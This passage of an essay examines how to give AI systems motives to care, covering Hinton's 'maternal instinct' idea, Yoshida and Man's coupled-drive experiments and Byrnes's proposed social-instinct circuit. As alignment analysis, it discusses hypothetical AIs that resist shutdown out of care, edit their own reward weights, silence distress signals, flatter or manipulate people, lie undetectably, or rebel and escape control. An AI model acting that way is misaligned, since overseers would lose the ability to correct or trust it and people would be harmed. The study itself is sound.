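*Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) adds that Claude's representations of emotion vary mainly along dimensions close to valence and arousal, two of Mikeda and Goertzel's six modulators. The resemblance is suggestive, but a model could organise emotion concepts this way merely because people write about them this way. Claude also represents the current speaker's emotion separately from the other person's, so an active "desperate" representation might describe a character rather than Claude's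 own state.

Goldenberg and Gross doubt that these representations amount to functional emotions. Fear narrows a person's attention and speeds up their decisions for as long as it lasts. They argue that the representations in Claude change what the model writes without reorganising how it processes information. On their account, Claude has emotion concepts but lacks what PSI theory calls modulators. They also object that human emotions have variable signatures in the brain, while Claude's are consistent. This objection relies on the view of emotion that Barrett defends and Panksepp disputed, so it will persuade only readers who already accept that view.

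Goldenberg and Gross's point about processing is more important, but they infer it from the model's design and don't measure it. As they say, a language model runs the same sequence of computations for each word, but it recalculates how much attention to give each earlier word as the text changes. A model that reasons in writing can also reason for longer or shorter before it answers. Researchers could steer a model towards "desperate" and measure whether it considers fewer options, attends to less of the text or answers sooner, and whether the effect lasts after the steering stops. Goldenberg and Gross say that sustained changes of this kind would persuade them.

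Learned states such as Claude's representation of desperation differ from designed drives. A designer chooses a need's target and weight, and can read its current level from a variable. Claude's representation of desperation formed during training without anyone choosing it, and researchers had to search for it afterwards. It also has no known target, so nothing indicates how much would be enough, or that any action would satisfy it.

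Adding designed drives to a language model doesn't remove its learned states. In Mikeda and Goertzel's design, a language model helps suggest possible acts. The agent's log might record that it was calm and chose to empathise, while a representation of desperation inside the language model affected which acts the model suggested. Luo Lab's *How emotions affect LLMs* suggests that developers could monitor such states and intervene, as a psychiatrist might. A designer who relies on explicit drives would need that monitoring too, because the log covers only the variables the designer created.

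## Care as a need tied to another's welfare

A drive to care has to depend on someone else's condition, whereas most of the needs described so far depend on the agent's own state, such as its battery charge or its sense of competence. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, brought this idea to a wide audience in August 2025, when he told a conference in Las Vegas that developers should build "maternal instincts" into AI.

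### Hinton's proposal and LeCun's reply

Egan reports in *The 'godfather of AI' reveals the only way humanity can survive superintelligent AI* that Hinton expects AI systems to become much smarter than people and to find ways around any attempt to keep them submissive. Hinton also expects capable agents to develop two subgoals, staying alive and gaining more control, which is close to Omohundro's argument. He therefore thinks people will need some way to control a more intelligent being, and the only example he knows of is a mother "being controlled by her baby". He said it wasn't clear to him how to do this technically.

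According to BetaKit's *AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton says we must convince AI that it's our mother*, Hinton added at a Toronto conference in early 2026 that AI systems should care more about people than about themselves, and that only such systems could protect people from rogue ones. In October 2026 he considered an AI that can edit its own code. Magdaleno (2026), in *¿Y si el futuro de la IA es ser como una madre*, describes how Hinton compared it to a mother who would rather sleep when her baby cries, but wouldn't want to lose the instinct that gets her up because she knows the baby would suffer. Hinton thinks designers should make an AI that would, for the same reason, refuse to delete its care for people.

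Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, called the 2025 proposal a simplified version of his "objective-driven AI". According to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts*, LeCun wants systems that can act only to complete objectives people give them, within hard-wired guardrails. These include submission to humans, empathy, and many simple rules, such as not swinging an arm near people while holding a kitchen knife. LeCun compared the guardrails to animal instincts and drives.

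The two proposals differ more than LeCun suggested. Hinton doubts that submission will last once the machine is much smarter than its owners, while LeCun relies on it. Most of LeCun's simple rules are also prohibitions, so a household robot could obey every rule about knives and collisions while a toddler cried in the next room. Only empathy would give it a reason to go to the child. A designer who builds in both empathy and submission has to decide which takes priority when a parent tells the robot to ignore the crying.

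The philosopher Paul Thagard objects to the idea of maternal machines because maternal instincts in people depend on chemistry, physiology and neural mechanisms that computers don't have (Boran, 2026, *AI's 'maternal instinct' reveals a narrow view of gender roles*). On this view, a machine can at best simulate caring, and that doesn't guarantee how it will behave once its incentives change.

### How mammals come to care

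Hormones prepare a pregnant mammal to care for her young before they are born. Female rats that have never given birth usually avoid pups at first. Late in pregnancy, progesterone falls while oestrogen and prolactin rise, and during birth the brain releases oxytocin. These changes make pups attractive to the mother by the time her own arrive, so she looks after even her first litter.

Cues from the young then keep the care going. A rat pup outside the nest gets cold and makes calls too high for people to hear, and the mother finds it and carries it back. Smell, touch and suckling keep her interested after the hormones of late pregnancy have faded. The young have a matching drive in PANIC/GRIEF. Their cries arouse the same system in the parent, so the parent shares some of the distress and has a reason to end it.

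Rats can start caring for pups without the hormones of pregnancy. In 1967 the psychologist Jay Rosenblatt kept young pups with rats that had never given birth. After one to two weeks, the rats began to retrieve the pups and look after them. Males did the same, and so did females without ovaries.

Human care also takes time to develop and varies from one parent to another. Harrison Dupré, in *The "Godfather of AI" Has a Bizarre Plan to Save Humanity*, doubts that a maternal instinct exists, because many women feel no immediate connection with their baby and the bond often develops through learning. This is a good argument against an instinct that appears fully formed when the baby is born, but a weaker one against an innate readiness to learn to care, which is closer to what Panksepp meant by a primary emotional system. A designer who copied such a system would have to provide both the readiness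 and the months of contact in which care is learned.

### Whether a machine needs the chemistry

Thagard's objection is strongest if care means a feeling of tenderness, but a drive can work without feeling. A drive to care only has to grow when someone else is in need, change what the agent does and learns, and weaken when that person is better off. In a rat, hormones raise the response to pups at the right time, and a program can do the same by raising a number. Rosenblatt's rats suggest that even in animals, more than one thing can trigger care. They don't show that care can work without chemistry, because their brains still had the usual chemical messengers.

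Hormones may matter more for keeping the drive to care in place. A mother can't lower her own oxytocin at will, but an agent with access to its own memory might be able to change the number that sets how much it cares. The worry that an agent could change its own incentives is therefore serious, though it applies to any motive stored in software, not just those modelled on hormones.

### Modelling attachment

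One early model of this bond simulates the child's side. In 2008 the computer scientist Ian Horswill built animated characters, including a child that plays near its parent and returns when frightened. Psychologists call this using the parent as a secure base.

A simple model can produce this pattern with a few numbers. The child has a constant urge to explore of 0.5, and an anxiety that starts at zero and rises by 0.1 with each step away from the parent. It turns back when its anxiety exceeds its urge to explore, which happens after six steps, at 0.6. If a loud noise adds 0.4, the child turns back after two steps. Contact with the parent lowers the anxiety. To avoid dithering, the child also needs a switching threshold that keeps it with the parent until it is properly calm.

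Hinton needs the parent's drive instead, because a robot with the child's drive would follow its owner around. The parent's drive has to rise with the child's distress. The two drives can be linked by making the child cry louder as its anxiety rises, and making the parent's urge to respond stronger as the cry gets louder.

### Coupling one agent's needs to another's

Yoshida and Man (2024), in *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality*, tested the parent's side with agents that earn reward by bringing their needs closer to a set point. They wanted to know whether an agent helps because it can see another's need or only if the need also affects it. They compared four kinds of agent:

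- One had no information about its partner's energy and no stake in it.
- One could observe its partner's energy but earned reward only for its own, which Yoshida and Man call cognitive empathy.
- One couldn't observe its partner's energy, but its partner's drive counted as part of its own, which they call affective empathy.
- One had both.

For the coupled agents, the drive that determines reward is

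$$D = D_{\text{self}} + w\,D_{\text{partner}}$$

with $w = 0.5$, so the partner's need counts half as much as the agent's own.

The first simulated world imitates an experiment in which capuchin monkeys shared food through a mesh. A helper has food, and its partner can't act. Each agent's energy is either high or low. It drops from high to low with a probability of 0.1 per step and stays low until the agent eats. At each step, the helper either eats, which makes its own energy high, or passes the food, which makes its partner's energy high. The episode ends if either agent's energy stays low for ten steps in a row.

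The drive is the negative logarithm of how desirable a state is. Yoshida and Man set desirability at 0.95 for high energy and 0.05 for low, so the drive is about 0.05 when energy is high and 3.00 when it is low. Suppose the helper's energy is high and its partner's is low. Eating keeps the helper's energy high, whereas passing the food carries a 10 per cent chance of a drop, which is an expected rise in drive of 0.1 × 2.94, or about 0.29. An uncoupled helper gains nothing from taking that risk, so it should always eat, even if it can see that its partner is starving. For a coupled helper with $w$ = 0.5, restoring its partner's energy is worth 0.5 × 2.94 = 1.47, so it should pass the food. If the helper looks only one step ahead, any $w$ above 0.1 is enough to make passing the better choice.

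The trained agents behaved accordingly in 20 runs of each kind. Uncoupled helpers rarely passed food, whether or not they could see their partner's energy, and their episodes stayed short. Coupled helpers kept both agents going for long episodes, up to a limit of 2,000 steps. Those that couldn't see their partner's energy passed food often and gave the partner more than it needed, while those that could see it passed food mainly when it was low.

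The agents that only observed failed because the reward, as Yoshida and Man defined it, gave them nothing to gain by helping in this world. An agent that needed its partner alive for its own purposes might help without any coupling. The result still counts against the hope that a machine will be kind once it understands people well enough. Like Sarma and Hay's robot that cooked the cat, a machine could know exactly what its owners feel and still have no motive to act on it.

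### Fetching, carrying and rescuing

In the second world, helping takes planning. The partner is stuck at the left end of a row of five positions, and the food is at the right end. The helper has to pick up food, carry it across and hand it over. Energy is now a continuous quantity with a set point of 0. It falls by 0.003 per step and rises by 0.1 with each meal, and the episode ends if either agent's energy goes below −1 or above 1.

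A meal sustains an agent for about 33 steps. The helper can fetch and deliver one meal, walk back, and pick up and eat another in 12 steps, so it can easily feed both agents. Only the coupled helpers learned to do so. Coupled helpers that couldn't see their partner's energy fed the partner indiscriminately, as before.

The third world is an open field in which both agents can move, eat and share. An agent whose energy falls below −0.7 can't move until the other feeds it. While both are mobile, each also has a 0.0005 chance per step of an accident that immobilises it, so a pair can expect one accident about every 1,000 steps. Energy falls by 0.001 per step here, and an agent dies at −1, so its partner has about 300 steps to rescue it. In one recorded episode, a coupled agent fetched food, brought it to its immobile partner and got it moving again. The uncoupled agents didn't learn to help,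 although in this world each might later have needed rescuing itself.

### Reading another's need from its face

In these experiments the simulator reported the partner's exact energy. A real helper has to infer need from faces, cries and posture. Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, therefore gave each agent an "expression", a set of five numbers that a fixed network computes from its energy. The helper learns to read expressions in three steps:

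1. It observes its own expression $v_{\text{self}}$ and its own energy $s_{\text{self}}$, and trains a second network, the decoder, to recover the energy from the expression.
2. It applies the decoder to its partner's expression, which gives an estimate $\tilde{s}_{\text{partner}} = \text{dec}(v_{\text{partner}})$.
3. It adds the estimated need to its own drive: $D = s_{\text{self}}^2 + w\,\tilde{s}_{\text{partner}}^2$, again with $w = 0.5$.

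The helper thus learns what an expression means from its own expressions when it is hungry. Yoshida and Man tested this in the row of five positions, giving some helpers their partner's expression as it was and others the decoder's estimate. The table gives the average number of steps both agents survived, with 95 per cent confidence intervals over 20 runs.

| Helper | Trained decoder | Untrained decoder |
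|---|---|---|
| Observes the expression, not coupled | 356 ± 29 | 368 ± 31 |
| Observes the estimate, not coupled | 342 ± 36 | 295 ± 26 |
| Coupled, observes neither | 2,147 ± 558 | 1,628 ± 795 |
| Coupled, observes the expression | 2,625 ± 499 | 1,125 ± 802 |
| Coupled, observes the estimate | 2,812 ± 368 | 1,182 ± 791 |

A partner that starts at its set point and never eats lasts about 333 steps, so the uncoupled helpers did about as well as if they had ignored it. Coupling raised survival at least sixfold with a trained decoder. Coupled helpers that could also observe their partner did better on average than those that couldn't, but the intervals overlap.

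Helpers with an untrained decoder also kept their partners alive much longer than uncoupled helpers did, which surprised Yoshida and Man. This may be because even a random network's output changes when the partner's expression changes. Feeding the partner would then happen to lower the estimated need in some runs but not in others, which would also explain the wide intervals.

The method depends on both agents having the same link between energy and expression. A household robot doesn't cry when its battery is low, so it can't learn what a toddler's cry means by watching itself. It would have to learn from examples that people have labelled, or from what happens after the cry. Yoshida and Man also tried only one weight, and their agents had a single need that the helper could always meet. Within those limits, their result meets part of Thagard's objection, because one extra term in a formula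 produced reliable helping without hormones.

### Favouring one's own

With more than two agents, the designer has to choose a weight for each of the others:

$$D = D_{\text{self}} + \sum_j w_j D_j$$

Unequal weights produce favouritism. Suppose the robot gives its owners' child a weight of 0.5 and a neighbour's child a weight of 0.05. The first child has a minor complaint, with a deficit of 0.3, and the second is in serious trouble, with a deficit of 0.8. The robot's gain from helping each child is the weight multiplied by the square of the deficit. This is 0.045 for the first child and 0.032 for the second, so the robot attends to the minor complaint first.

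Mammals offer models of both narrow and broad care. A ewe learns the smell of her own lamb within hours of its birth and then drives other lambs away, whereas a mother rat accepts strange pups placed in her nest. A designer who models an AI on maternal care therefore still has to decide how widely that care should extend. The choice matters for Hinton's hope that caring AIs will protect people from rogue ones. If each company's AI cared mainly about its own customers, it might treat other people, or the AIs that look after them, as threats.

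A robot could neglect strangers even if its designer gave everyone's welfare equal weight. If it reads others by comparison with itself, it will be most accurate about those who express their needs as it does. It could miss the distress of a child who goes quiet when frightened, however much weight the designer gave that child's welfare.

### Too much care

Yoshida and Man's helpers overfed their partners, a mild case of overprotection, because they couldn't see when to stop. Letting them see the partner's energy largely fixed the problem. Overprotection is harder to fix when the formula leaves out one of the other's needs.

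A toddler learning to walk falls often and cries. If the robot's drive includes the toddler's distress but not the need to learn, its best policy is to carry the child everywhere. Counting the crying that walking will later prevent barely helps, because that benefit is so distant. With the discount of 0.99 per step that Yoshida and Man used, a benefit 1,000 steps away counts for less than a ten-thousandth of its value. The designer has to treat practice and independence as present needs, with their own terms in the formula.

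Hinton wants AI to give people more than comfort. BetaKit reports that one of his slides in Toronto described an AI that wants people to be happy and "to realize their full but rather limited potential". A presidential column published by the Association for Psychological Science describes parenting as creating autonomous beings who share their parents' values and goals but can also change or reject them. Ordinary parents therefore raise children who will eventually run their own lives, whereas people in Hinton's comparison remain babies permanently. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li objected on similar grounds, and Egan quotes her call for AI that preserves human dignity and agency.

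The comparison also exaggerates how much control a baby has. A cry makes a mother come, but she decides whether the baby gets milk, a nap or medicine, and she won't give it scissors however loudly it cries. An AI with the same drive would respond to human distress but could still overrule human choices, such as the choice to ride a motorcycle. Hinton has said that people need AI mothers instead of assistants because "you can't fire your mother" (quoted in Boran), but this would also mean that people couldn't dismiss an AI mother that had become overprotective.

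### Quieting the cry

A helper that infers need from signals is rewarded when the signals change, even if the need doesn't. Yoshida and Man's helpers couldn't exploit this, because feeding their partner was the only way to change its expression. A robot in a house would have many other ways. It could distract a hungry child with a cartoon, or close the door so that its microphone no longer picks up the crying. Panksepp's puppies show that a signal can stop while the need remains, since a low dose of morphine quietened their cries without bringing their mother back.

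Rewarding signs of happiness has the same weakness. *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* quotes LeCun's suggestion that a machine could be motivated to empathize by feeling "good" when it perceives joy in nearby humans. A robot with only that drive could satisfy it by making people laugh while their dinner burned, or by avoiding anyone who was grieving. The designer can reduce the problem by having the robot check for possible causes of distress, such as how long ago the child ate, as well as listen for cries, and by keeping its estimate of the child's need unchanged when the child is out of sight.

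The set-point formula prevents one form of abuse. It subtracts reward as needs grow, so the robot gains nothing by upsetting the child and then soothing it.

Hinton's argument about self-editing faces the same difficulty as the closed door. If a crying child's drive is 0.36, it adds 0.18 to the robot's own. By setting $w$ to zero, the robot immediately lowers its recorded drive by 0.18, as much as if it had fully comforted the child. An agent that seeks this reward has the same opportunity as Metoyer's agents had with their button. Hinton's mother keeps her instinct because she judges the change by what would happen to the baby. A robot would reach the same conclusion only if it predicted the child's later condition and judged it using the weight it had before the edit. Coupling alone doesn't make a robot judge changes this way, so designers would have to build that in too.

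### The carer's own needs

The value of $w$ determines how much the robot will give up to help the child. Suppose the robot has a battery deficit of 0.6 and the child has a deficit of 0.8, and the robot can reduce either by 0.2. Charging lowers the robot's squared deficit from 0.36 to 0.16, a gain of 0.20. Comforting the child lowers the child's squared deficit from 0.64 to 0.36, which counts as a gain of 0.28 × $w$. With $w = 0.5$, that gain is 0.14, so the robot charges first. It comforts the child first if $w$ is above about 0.71.

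Hinton asks for AI systems that care more about people than about themselves, which means giving a person's welfare a weight above 1, relative to the robot's own. Ten people with weights of only 0.5 would also outweigh the robot, because together they count five times as much. A robot that considered only the next step might then go from one person to another until its battery died. In Yoshida and Man's open field, a helper that neglected itself like this would become immobile and need rescuing.

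An agent that plans further ahead would look after itself for the sake of the people who depend on it, much as a nursing mother has to eat to feed her baby. Care therefore doesn't remove the survival subgoal that worries Hinton. Even a robot that gave its own needs no weight would have a reason to stay switched on while a child was crying, and the more it cared, the more strongly it would resist a parent who tried to switch it off. To prevent this, a designer needs something besides care, such as the submission to humans that LeCun proposes, but Hinton expects a much smarter machine to escape that kind of control.

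## Connecting innate drives to learned ideas about people

A designer can build in a response to crying before a robot has learned anything, because a cry has a recognisable sound. But suppose the household robot receives a text message saying that the family's daughter has fallen off her bike at school. With no cry to hear, the robot can respond only if it knows who the daughter is, what a fall does to a person and that she is probably in pain. It learns all this after the designer has written its drives, so the drive to care has to respond to ideas the robot didn't have then.

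Brains seem to have solved the problem of connecting innate drives to learned ideas about people, since people feel distress when they read that a friend is hurt. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher at Astera, calls this the symbol grounding problem. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024), he proposed a circuit that might solve it in people, and he has since considered whether engineers could build something similar into an AI.

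### A part that learns and a part that steers

Byrnes divides the brain into two parts. The Learning Subsystem, which includes the cortex, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum, starts out with random connections and learns from experience. Genes specify the circuits of the Steering Subsystem, which is mostly the hypothalamus and brainstem. This subsystem supplies the innate drives, which act as the brain's reward function. *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, an essay in Asterisk that endorses this view, compares the learning part to a neural network, with the steering part setting the goals and rewards that shape what the network learns.

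Innate drives are hard to connect to learned ideas about people because learned knowledge comes without labels. Byrnes imagines a typical piece of it as "pattern 387294 implies pattern 579823". If pattern 387294 means "my friend is hurt" in one brain, it will mean something else in another, so the genes can't contain an instruction to feel bad whenever it is active. A designer faces the same problem with a neural network, because nobody knows before training which internal activity will represent a particular person.

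According to Byrnes, most evolutionary psychologists doubt that the brain learns so much from scratch and think the genes build in much more. If they are right, evolution had an easier problem to solve than he supposes, but an engineer whose network starts from random values would still face the harder one.

### From detecting a person to a reward

Suppose Ana's friend Ben rings to say that he has fallen off a bike and cut his hand. In Byrnes's proposal, her distress comes about in five steps:

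1. Innate detectors in the brainstem respond to simple signs of another person, such as a face, a gait, a voice or a touch. They switch on a signal that Byrnes calls the "thinking of a conspecific" flag. (A conspecific is a member of the same species.)
2. A small learning unit, called a short-term predictor, takes in what the cortex is currently representing and learns to predict when the flag will come on. Once Ana knows Ben, the thought of him is enough to switch the flag on, even if she only reads his name.
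3. When a detector fires, attention jumps to whatever set it off, and the predictor learns from the thoughts that follow. Without this jump, someone who was daydreaming about a singer when a spider appeared would learn to fear the singer.
4. The flag briefly turns Ana's attention away from her own bodily feelings. The part of her cortex that represents feelings then settles on whatever fits her other thoughts, which are about Ben, so it represents pain. Another predictor, which has learned from Ana's own pains and pleasures, signals displeasure. Because the flag is on, the Steering Subsystem treats this as Ben's displeasure and not hers.
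5. A setting that runs from friend to enemy determines whether Ben's displeasure is bad or good for Ana. Her momentary arousal, which reflects how much seems to be at stake, determines how strongly she reacts.

The circuit solves the grounding problem in the fourth step. The Steering Subsystem has innate signals for pleasure, pain and arousal, though not for bicycles or text messages, and Ana's own experience has already connected those signals to patterns in her cortex. As a result, social instincts can respond directly only to what other people seem to feel, not to what they see or think.

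The predictor in the fourth step must learn only while Ana is attending to her own body. If it also learned while she was thinking about Ben, her own hand would be fine, and the predictor would soon stop signalling displeasure at his injuries. Yoshida and Man's helpers learned to read faces from their own expressions in a similar way, but the program specified which face belonged to the partner.

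Byrnes presents the last step as a diagram. A simple formula for it, which applies only while the flag is on, would be

$$r = f \times a \times p$$

where $p$ is the other person's apparent pleasure, from −1 to 1, $f$ is the friend-or-enemy setting, also from −1 to 1, and $a$ is arousal, from 0 to 1. If $f$ is negative, an enemy's suffering produces a positive reward, which is spite.

### Sympathy and approval

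*Social drives 1* (Byrnes, 2025) sorts the circuit's rewards into four kinds:

| | The other person is thinking about something else | The other person is thinking about me |
|---|---|---|
| Friend | Sympathy Reward | Approval Reward |
| Enemy | Schadenfreude Reward | Provocation Reward |

Sympathy Reward makes people want their friends to be happy and not to suffer, and Approval Reward makes them want their friends to like, admire and thank them. Byrnes thinks a single circuit produces both rewards. Several of the innate detectors respond when someone makes eye contact, turns to face us or calls out, which is usually when that person is thinking about us.

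Ana's afternoon with Ben involves both kinds. Suppose that she had lent him the bike and forgotten to tighten the brake. The friend setting for Ben is 0.8 and Ana's arousal is 0.5 to begin with:

- Ben's pain, at −0.9, gives Ana a Sympathy Reward of 0.8 × 0.5 × (−0.9) = −0.36, so she goes to help.
- Once she has bandaged his hand, his discomfort is only −0.2 and her reward rises to −0.08.
- Ben looks up and thanks her. Eye contact raises her arousal to 0.9, and his pleasure of 0.7 gives her an Approval Reward of about 0.50.
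- If she then admits that she forgot the brake, his annoyance, at −0.5, gives her −0.36.

Relieving Ben's pain only brings Ana's reward back toward zero, yet people often feel better than usual after helping someone. Byrnes attributes the extra pleasure to approval.

Wanting immediate approval gives Ana a reason to keep quiet about the brake. But the circuit also responds to imagined people, so it can respond when she pictures what Ben, or someone she admires, would think of a friend who hid such a thing. Byrnes argues that rewards of this kind gradually produce a self-image that people take pride in. If Ana is proud of her honesty, admitting the mistake may feel better than hiding it.

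Rewards shape what Ana wants as well as how she feels. In Byrnes's terms, a desire is a learned idea, such as "Ben is feeling better", that was active just before a reward and now seems good in itself. It lasts only as long as it keeps predicting reward. This is why the circuit has to respond to the thought of Ben as well as to seeing or hearing him. If Ana felt distress only while she heard his voice, she would learn to relieve it by hanging up.

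Approval Reward also supports social norms, since people avoid what their friends would disapprove of. A commenter on *Social drives 2* (Byrnes, 2025) pointed out that this explains how a norm persists but not how it starts, especially a harmless norm about clothes. Byrnes agreed that this was a good objection and suggested that the earliest social patterns had non-social causes.

### Why sympathy alone would go wrong

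Sympathy Reward depends on what people feel, not on what they want. Injecting Ben with heroin might raise his pleasure to 1 and Ana's reward to 0.40, more than any bandage could. Byrnes thinks people feel some pull toward such acts, such as slipping an antidepressant into an unhappy friend's drink, and he mentions lobotomies as a historical case. He expects a very capable AI with only sympathy to act on this pull without restraint. It might strap everyone to tables on heroin drips, or replace humanity with matter arranged to feel as much pleasure as possible.

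A set point for Ben's pleasure, like those in homeostatic designs, would remove the gain from exceeding it but would not stop Ana from using a drug to reach it.

The desire for approval would discourage Ana from drugging Ben, because he would be horrified to see her coming with a needle. But once the drug took effect, his horror would end and he might adore her. An agent that adds up approval over time would then have a further reason to drug him. The desire for approval protects Ben only if the agent cares what he thinks now, or is proud of respecting other people's choices. Byrnes therefore puts most of his hope in pride. He admits that the effects of approval are harder to predict than those of sympathy, and that the effects of both together are harder still.

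### How well supported the circuit is

Byrnes calls the innate detectors, the short-term predictors and the division into two subsystems "rock-solid" in his own mind. He feels "pretty good" about the steps involving attention and reading other people's feelings. He considers the circuit that turns those feelings into compassion or spite much more speculative, and oversimplified at best.

The best-supported claim is that animals respond innately to their own kind, because nearly all of them mate, fight or care for their young in characteristic ways. No one has identified the flag or the friend-or-enemy setting in a brain. Byrnes guesses that the flag is in the medial preoptic hypothalamus, and suggests looking for it by finding an innate face detector, tracing where its signals go and studying each destination.

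Experiments on rats are consistent with the proposal but don't rule out a simpler explanation. Márquez and colleagues found in 2015 that rats choose the arm of a maze that helps another rat, and Bartal and colleagues found in 2014 that rats free a trapped companion only if they feel friendly toward it. Byrnes concedes that both results could arise because rats find another rat's happy squeak rewarding, without representing how the other rat feels.

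The proposal also implies that someone who reacts weakly to a distant voice but strongly to eye contact should end up caring more about admiration than about other people's welfare, so calm thrill-seekers should tend to seek status. Byrnes hasn't checked this and doesn't consider it a strong prediction. In comments on *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa* (Byrnes, 2025), he suggested that sociopaths have weak Sympathy and Approval Rewards.

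Byrnes reports no test of the circuit in an artificial agent. The closest evidence comes from Yoshida and Man, whose simulated agents helped a partner once the partner's need counted as part of their own. This result supports the idea that a sympathy-like reward can produce helping, but it is not evidence about approval or pride, or about whether such a reward could attach to ideas an agent forms for itself.

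### Building the circuit into an AI

*Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (Byrnes, 2026) considers a hypothetical emergency in which somebody has discovered how the cortex and related brain areas produce intelligence, and has built a "brain-like" AI that learns by reinforcement. The AI is already powerful, lies when it benefits from lying, and doesn't care about people. Other groups will have their own within a year or two at most, and attempts to halt development have failed. The programmers ask Byrnes what to write in the reward function.

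In 2025 he called for a field of research on reward function design, because nobody knows what code would give such an AI good social motives. He starts from human instincts, since some people do end up kind and honest. *Endogenous alignment* endorses this line of work and compares it to raising children. Parents can teach a child to say "please" and not to hit, but only because the child already has instincts that make teaching possible.

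Byrnes would copy only some human social drives into an AI. He sees no use in AI safety for the circuits behind play, loneliness, love or lust, and would leave out spite by fixing the friend-or-enemy setting at "friend". An AI without spite could still oppose a bully out of sympathy for the victim. But the AI would use this circuitry to recognise other people's feelings by their resemblance to its own, so if it had never felt spite, it might fail to recognise it in others. He therefore considers giving the AI a very low level of spite, or including it only during training.

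A commenter doubted that anyone could separate a system's tendency to form alliances from its tendency to form enmities, because whatever produces one tends to produce the other. The commenter added that the two would become harder to separate as systems grew more capable, but offered no evidence beyond a general picture of how complex systems adapt. Still, a fixed setting in the reward function wouldn't stop an AI from working out that somebody stands in its way and treating that person as an opponent.

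The AI needs three ingredients:

- It needs concepts for human emotions, with labels that the reward function can use. The AI could have such emotions itself, as people do. Alternatively, it could learn about emotions by watching many videos, after which programmers would find the concepts inside it and label them. Byrnes leans toward the second method. He doubts that programmers could write the concepts by hand, because the hard part is how each emotion relates to everything else in the world.
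- It has to use these concepts when it notices or thinks about people. Ordinary machine learning can already detect faces and speech, and designers could add a small reward for paying attention to people.
- Those thoughts have to trigger social rewards. Videos could supply Sympathy Reward but not Approval Reward, because nobody in a video is thinking about the viewer. For approval, the AI would have to talk to live people who react to what it does.

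Designers could also choose whose approval counts by having a program recognise particular people. Byrnes notes that parents have no such control over whom their teenagers admire.

### Two routes to pride in honesty

Suppose the household robot has this circuit and forgot to check the brakes before the daughter's fall. Its designers want it to tell her parents that it forgot. Byrnes describes two ways people come to take pride in a trait such as honesty, and he sees them as the ends of a spectrum.

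On the person-first route, someone values a trait because people they admire value it. In Byrnes's example, a man becomes a proud wine expert because his friends think wine is great. Similarly, the robot would value honesty because the parents approve of it. The weakness is that the robot learns from the parents' reactions, which depend on how honest it seems. Suppose that, of 100 reports, 80 are true and welcome, 10 are truthful admissions of mistakes that annoy the parents, and 10 are pleasing lies that the parents believe. Honest reports win approval 80 times out of 90, while pleasing reports win it every time, so the robot has more reason to become pleasing than honest.

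On the desire-first route, the man starts out loving wine, comes to admire other people who love it, and then takes pride in being like them. Byrnes wants an AI to start with a dislike of confusion and a delight in understanding things. It would then admire people who explain things clearly and truthfully, and take pride in doing so itself. The safety benefit comes from this pride in sharing what it has understood. Curiosity alone wouldn't be enough, because a deceptive AI also benefits from understanding the world.

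Byrnes thinks some "cross-talk" between a person's own enthusiasm and their thoughts about others helps turn the enthusiasm into pride, but he is unsure how it works. He explains his own honesty this way, and admits that if he knew nothing about people he would never propose such a convoluted plan. One person's introspection is weak evidence that this mechanism exists, and even weaker evidence that it would work in a machine. Byrnes plans to look for better evidence in personality research, where differences between people might show how the strengths of innate drives affect adult character. A commenter who had looked into the same question warned that there was little research to build on.

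### An AI that seeks the truth

Byrnes would use this kind of pride to build what he calls a "truth-seeking disagreeable nerd AGI". The AI could read everything but not act on the world directly. It would try to work out how to protect humanity from a superintelligence that nobody controls, and would tell people what it had found even if they didn't like it. He compares this with three other motives:

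| What the AI would want | Byrnes's main objection |
|---|---|
| To work out the situation and tell people their options | People may ignore good advice |
| To solve one self-contained technical problem | He knows of no such problem whose solution would protect the world |
| To prevent dangerous superintelligence by itself | It would escape control, so everything would depend on its values |
| To help people with whatever they are doing | It would tend to flatter or manipulate them, and few people are working on the danger |

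Byrnes expects the first plan to fail too, but thinks the others are worse. It also requires the AI to care about the future by the right amount, and nobody knows how to set that. If the AI cared too little, it would give poor advice, and if it cared too much, it would break out to take charge itself. Another reader asked how an AI without a drive for status would choose which questions to pursue. Byrnes answered that it should have some long-term goals, as he does, along with pleasure in working things out and principles it is proud of.

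The longest exchange in the comments was about making the AI averse to risk instead of kind. The commenter argued that such an AI would prefer a small, certain payment to a gamble on seizing power, whatever its other goals. Byrnes replied with an example. A company asks its AI how to stop a rival's dangerous AI, and the company's AI can do one of three things:

- It can rebel, with a 50 per cent chance of controlling everything and a 50 per cent chance of getting nothing before the rival destroys it.
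- It can give flattering but useless advice, collect $500 and have the rival destroy it later.
- It can give honest advice. If people follow the advice, it collects $500 and survives. If they don't, it gets nothing and the rival destroys it.

Honest advice is a better option for the AI than rebellion only if people are more than 50 per cent likely to follow it, and Byrnes thinks the chance is lower than that for drastic advice. The commenter agreed that Byrnes had found a flaw, but expected the chance of success to rise well above 50 per cent if people let the AI carry out its own plans. Byrnes answered that an AI with that much freedom could take what it wanted, so a promise of payment would no longer influence it.

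### Who counts as a person

The circuit produces no sympathy for anyone it fails to recognise. Byrnes worries that an AI might be as indifferent to people as people are to bacteria, or might spend resources on the welfare of teddy bears. People can fail to sympathise with someone who is suffering because they aren't paying attention, don't see the sufferer as a person, regard the sufferer as an enemy or as unimportant, or wrongly believe the sufferer is fine.

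The reward also encourages some of these failures. Ana can end her −0.36 by helping Ben or, with less effort, by thinking about something else. Byrnes suggests that people still help partly because they like to see themselves as compassionate and partly because anxiety keeps their attention on the problem. An AI that had sympathy but lacked these other influences might learn to avoid thinking about people who need help.

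Byrnes would tune the AI to care about people but not animals, and let animals benefit from people's concern for them. A commenter raised the subtler problem that the AI's concern might fade with geographical or ideological distance. A stranger three times as far away as a neighbour would get a ninth of the concern if it fell with the square of distance, and 1/81 if it fell with the fourth power. An AI whose concern fell with the fourth power could seem kind to everyone who tested it and still sacrifice foreigners for small gains at home.

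### Good conduct without the risk of being caught

Byrnes presents some of his doubts as an argument between a pessimist and an optimist. The pessimist suspects that people are honest because they might be caught. When Byrnes is tempted to lie, he pictures himself being found out and feeling ashamed. A superintelligent AI could devise lies that nobody would discover, so it would not be restrained in this way. If it wanted admiration, it could also get more of it by altering people's minds than by deserving it.

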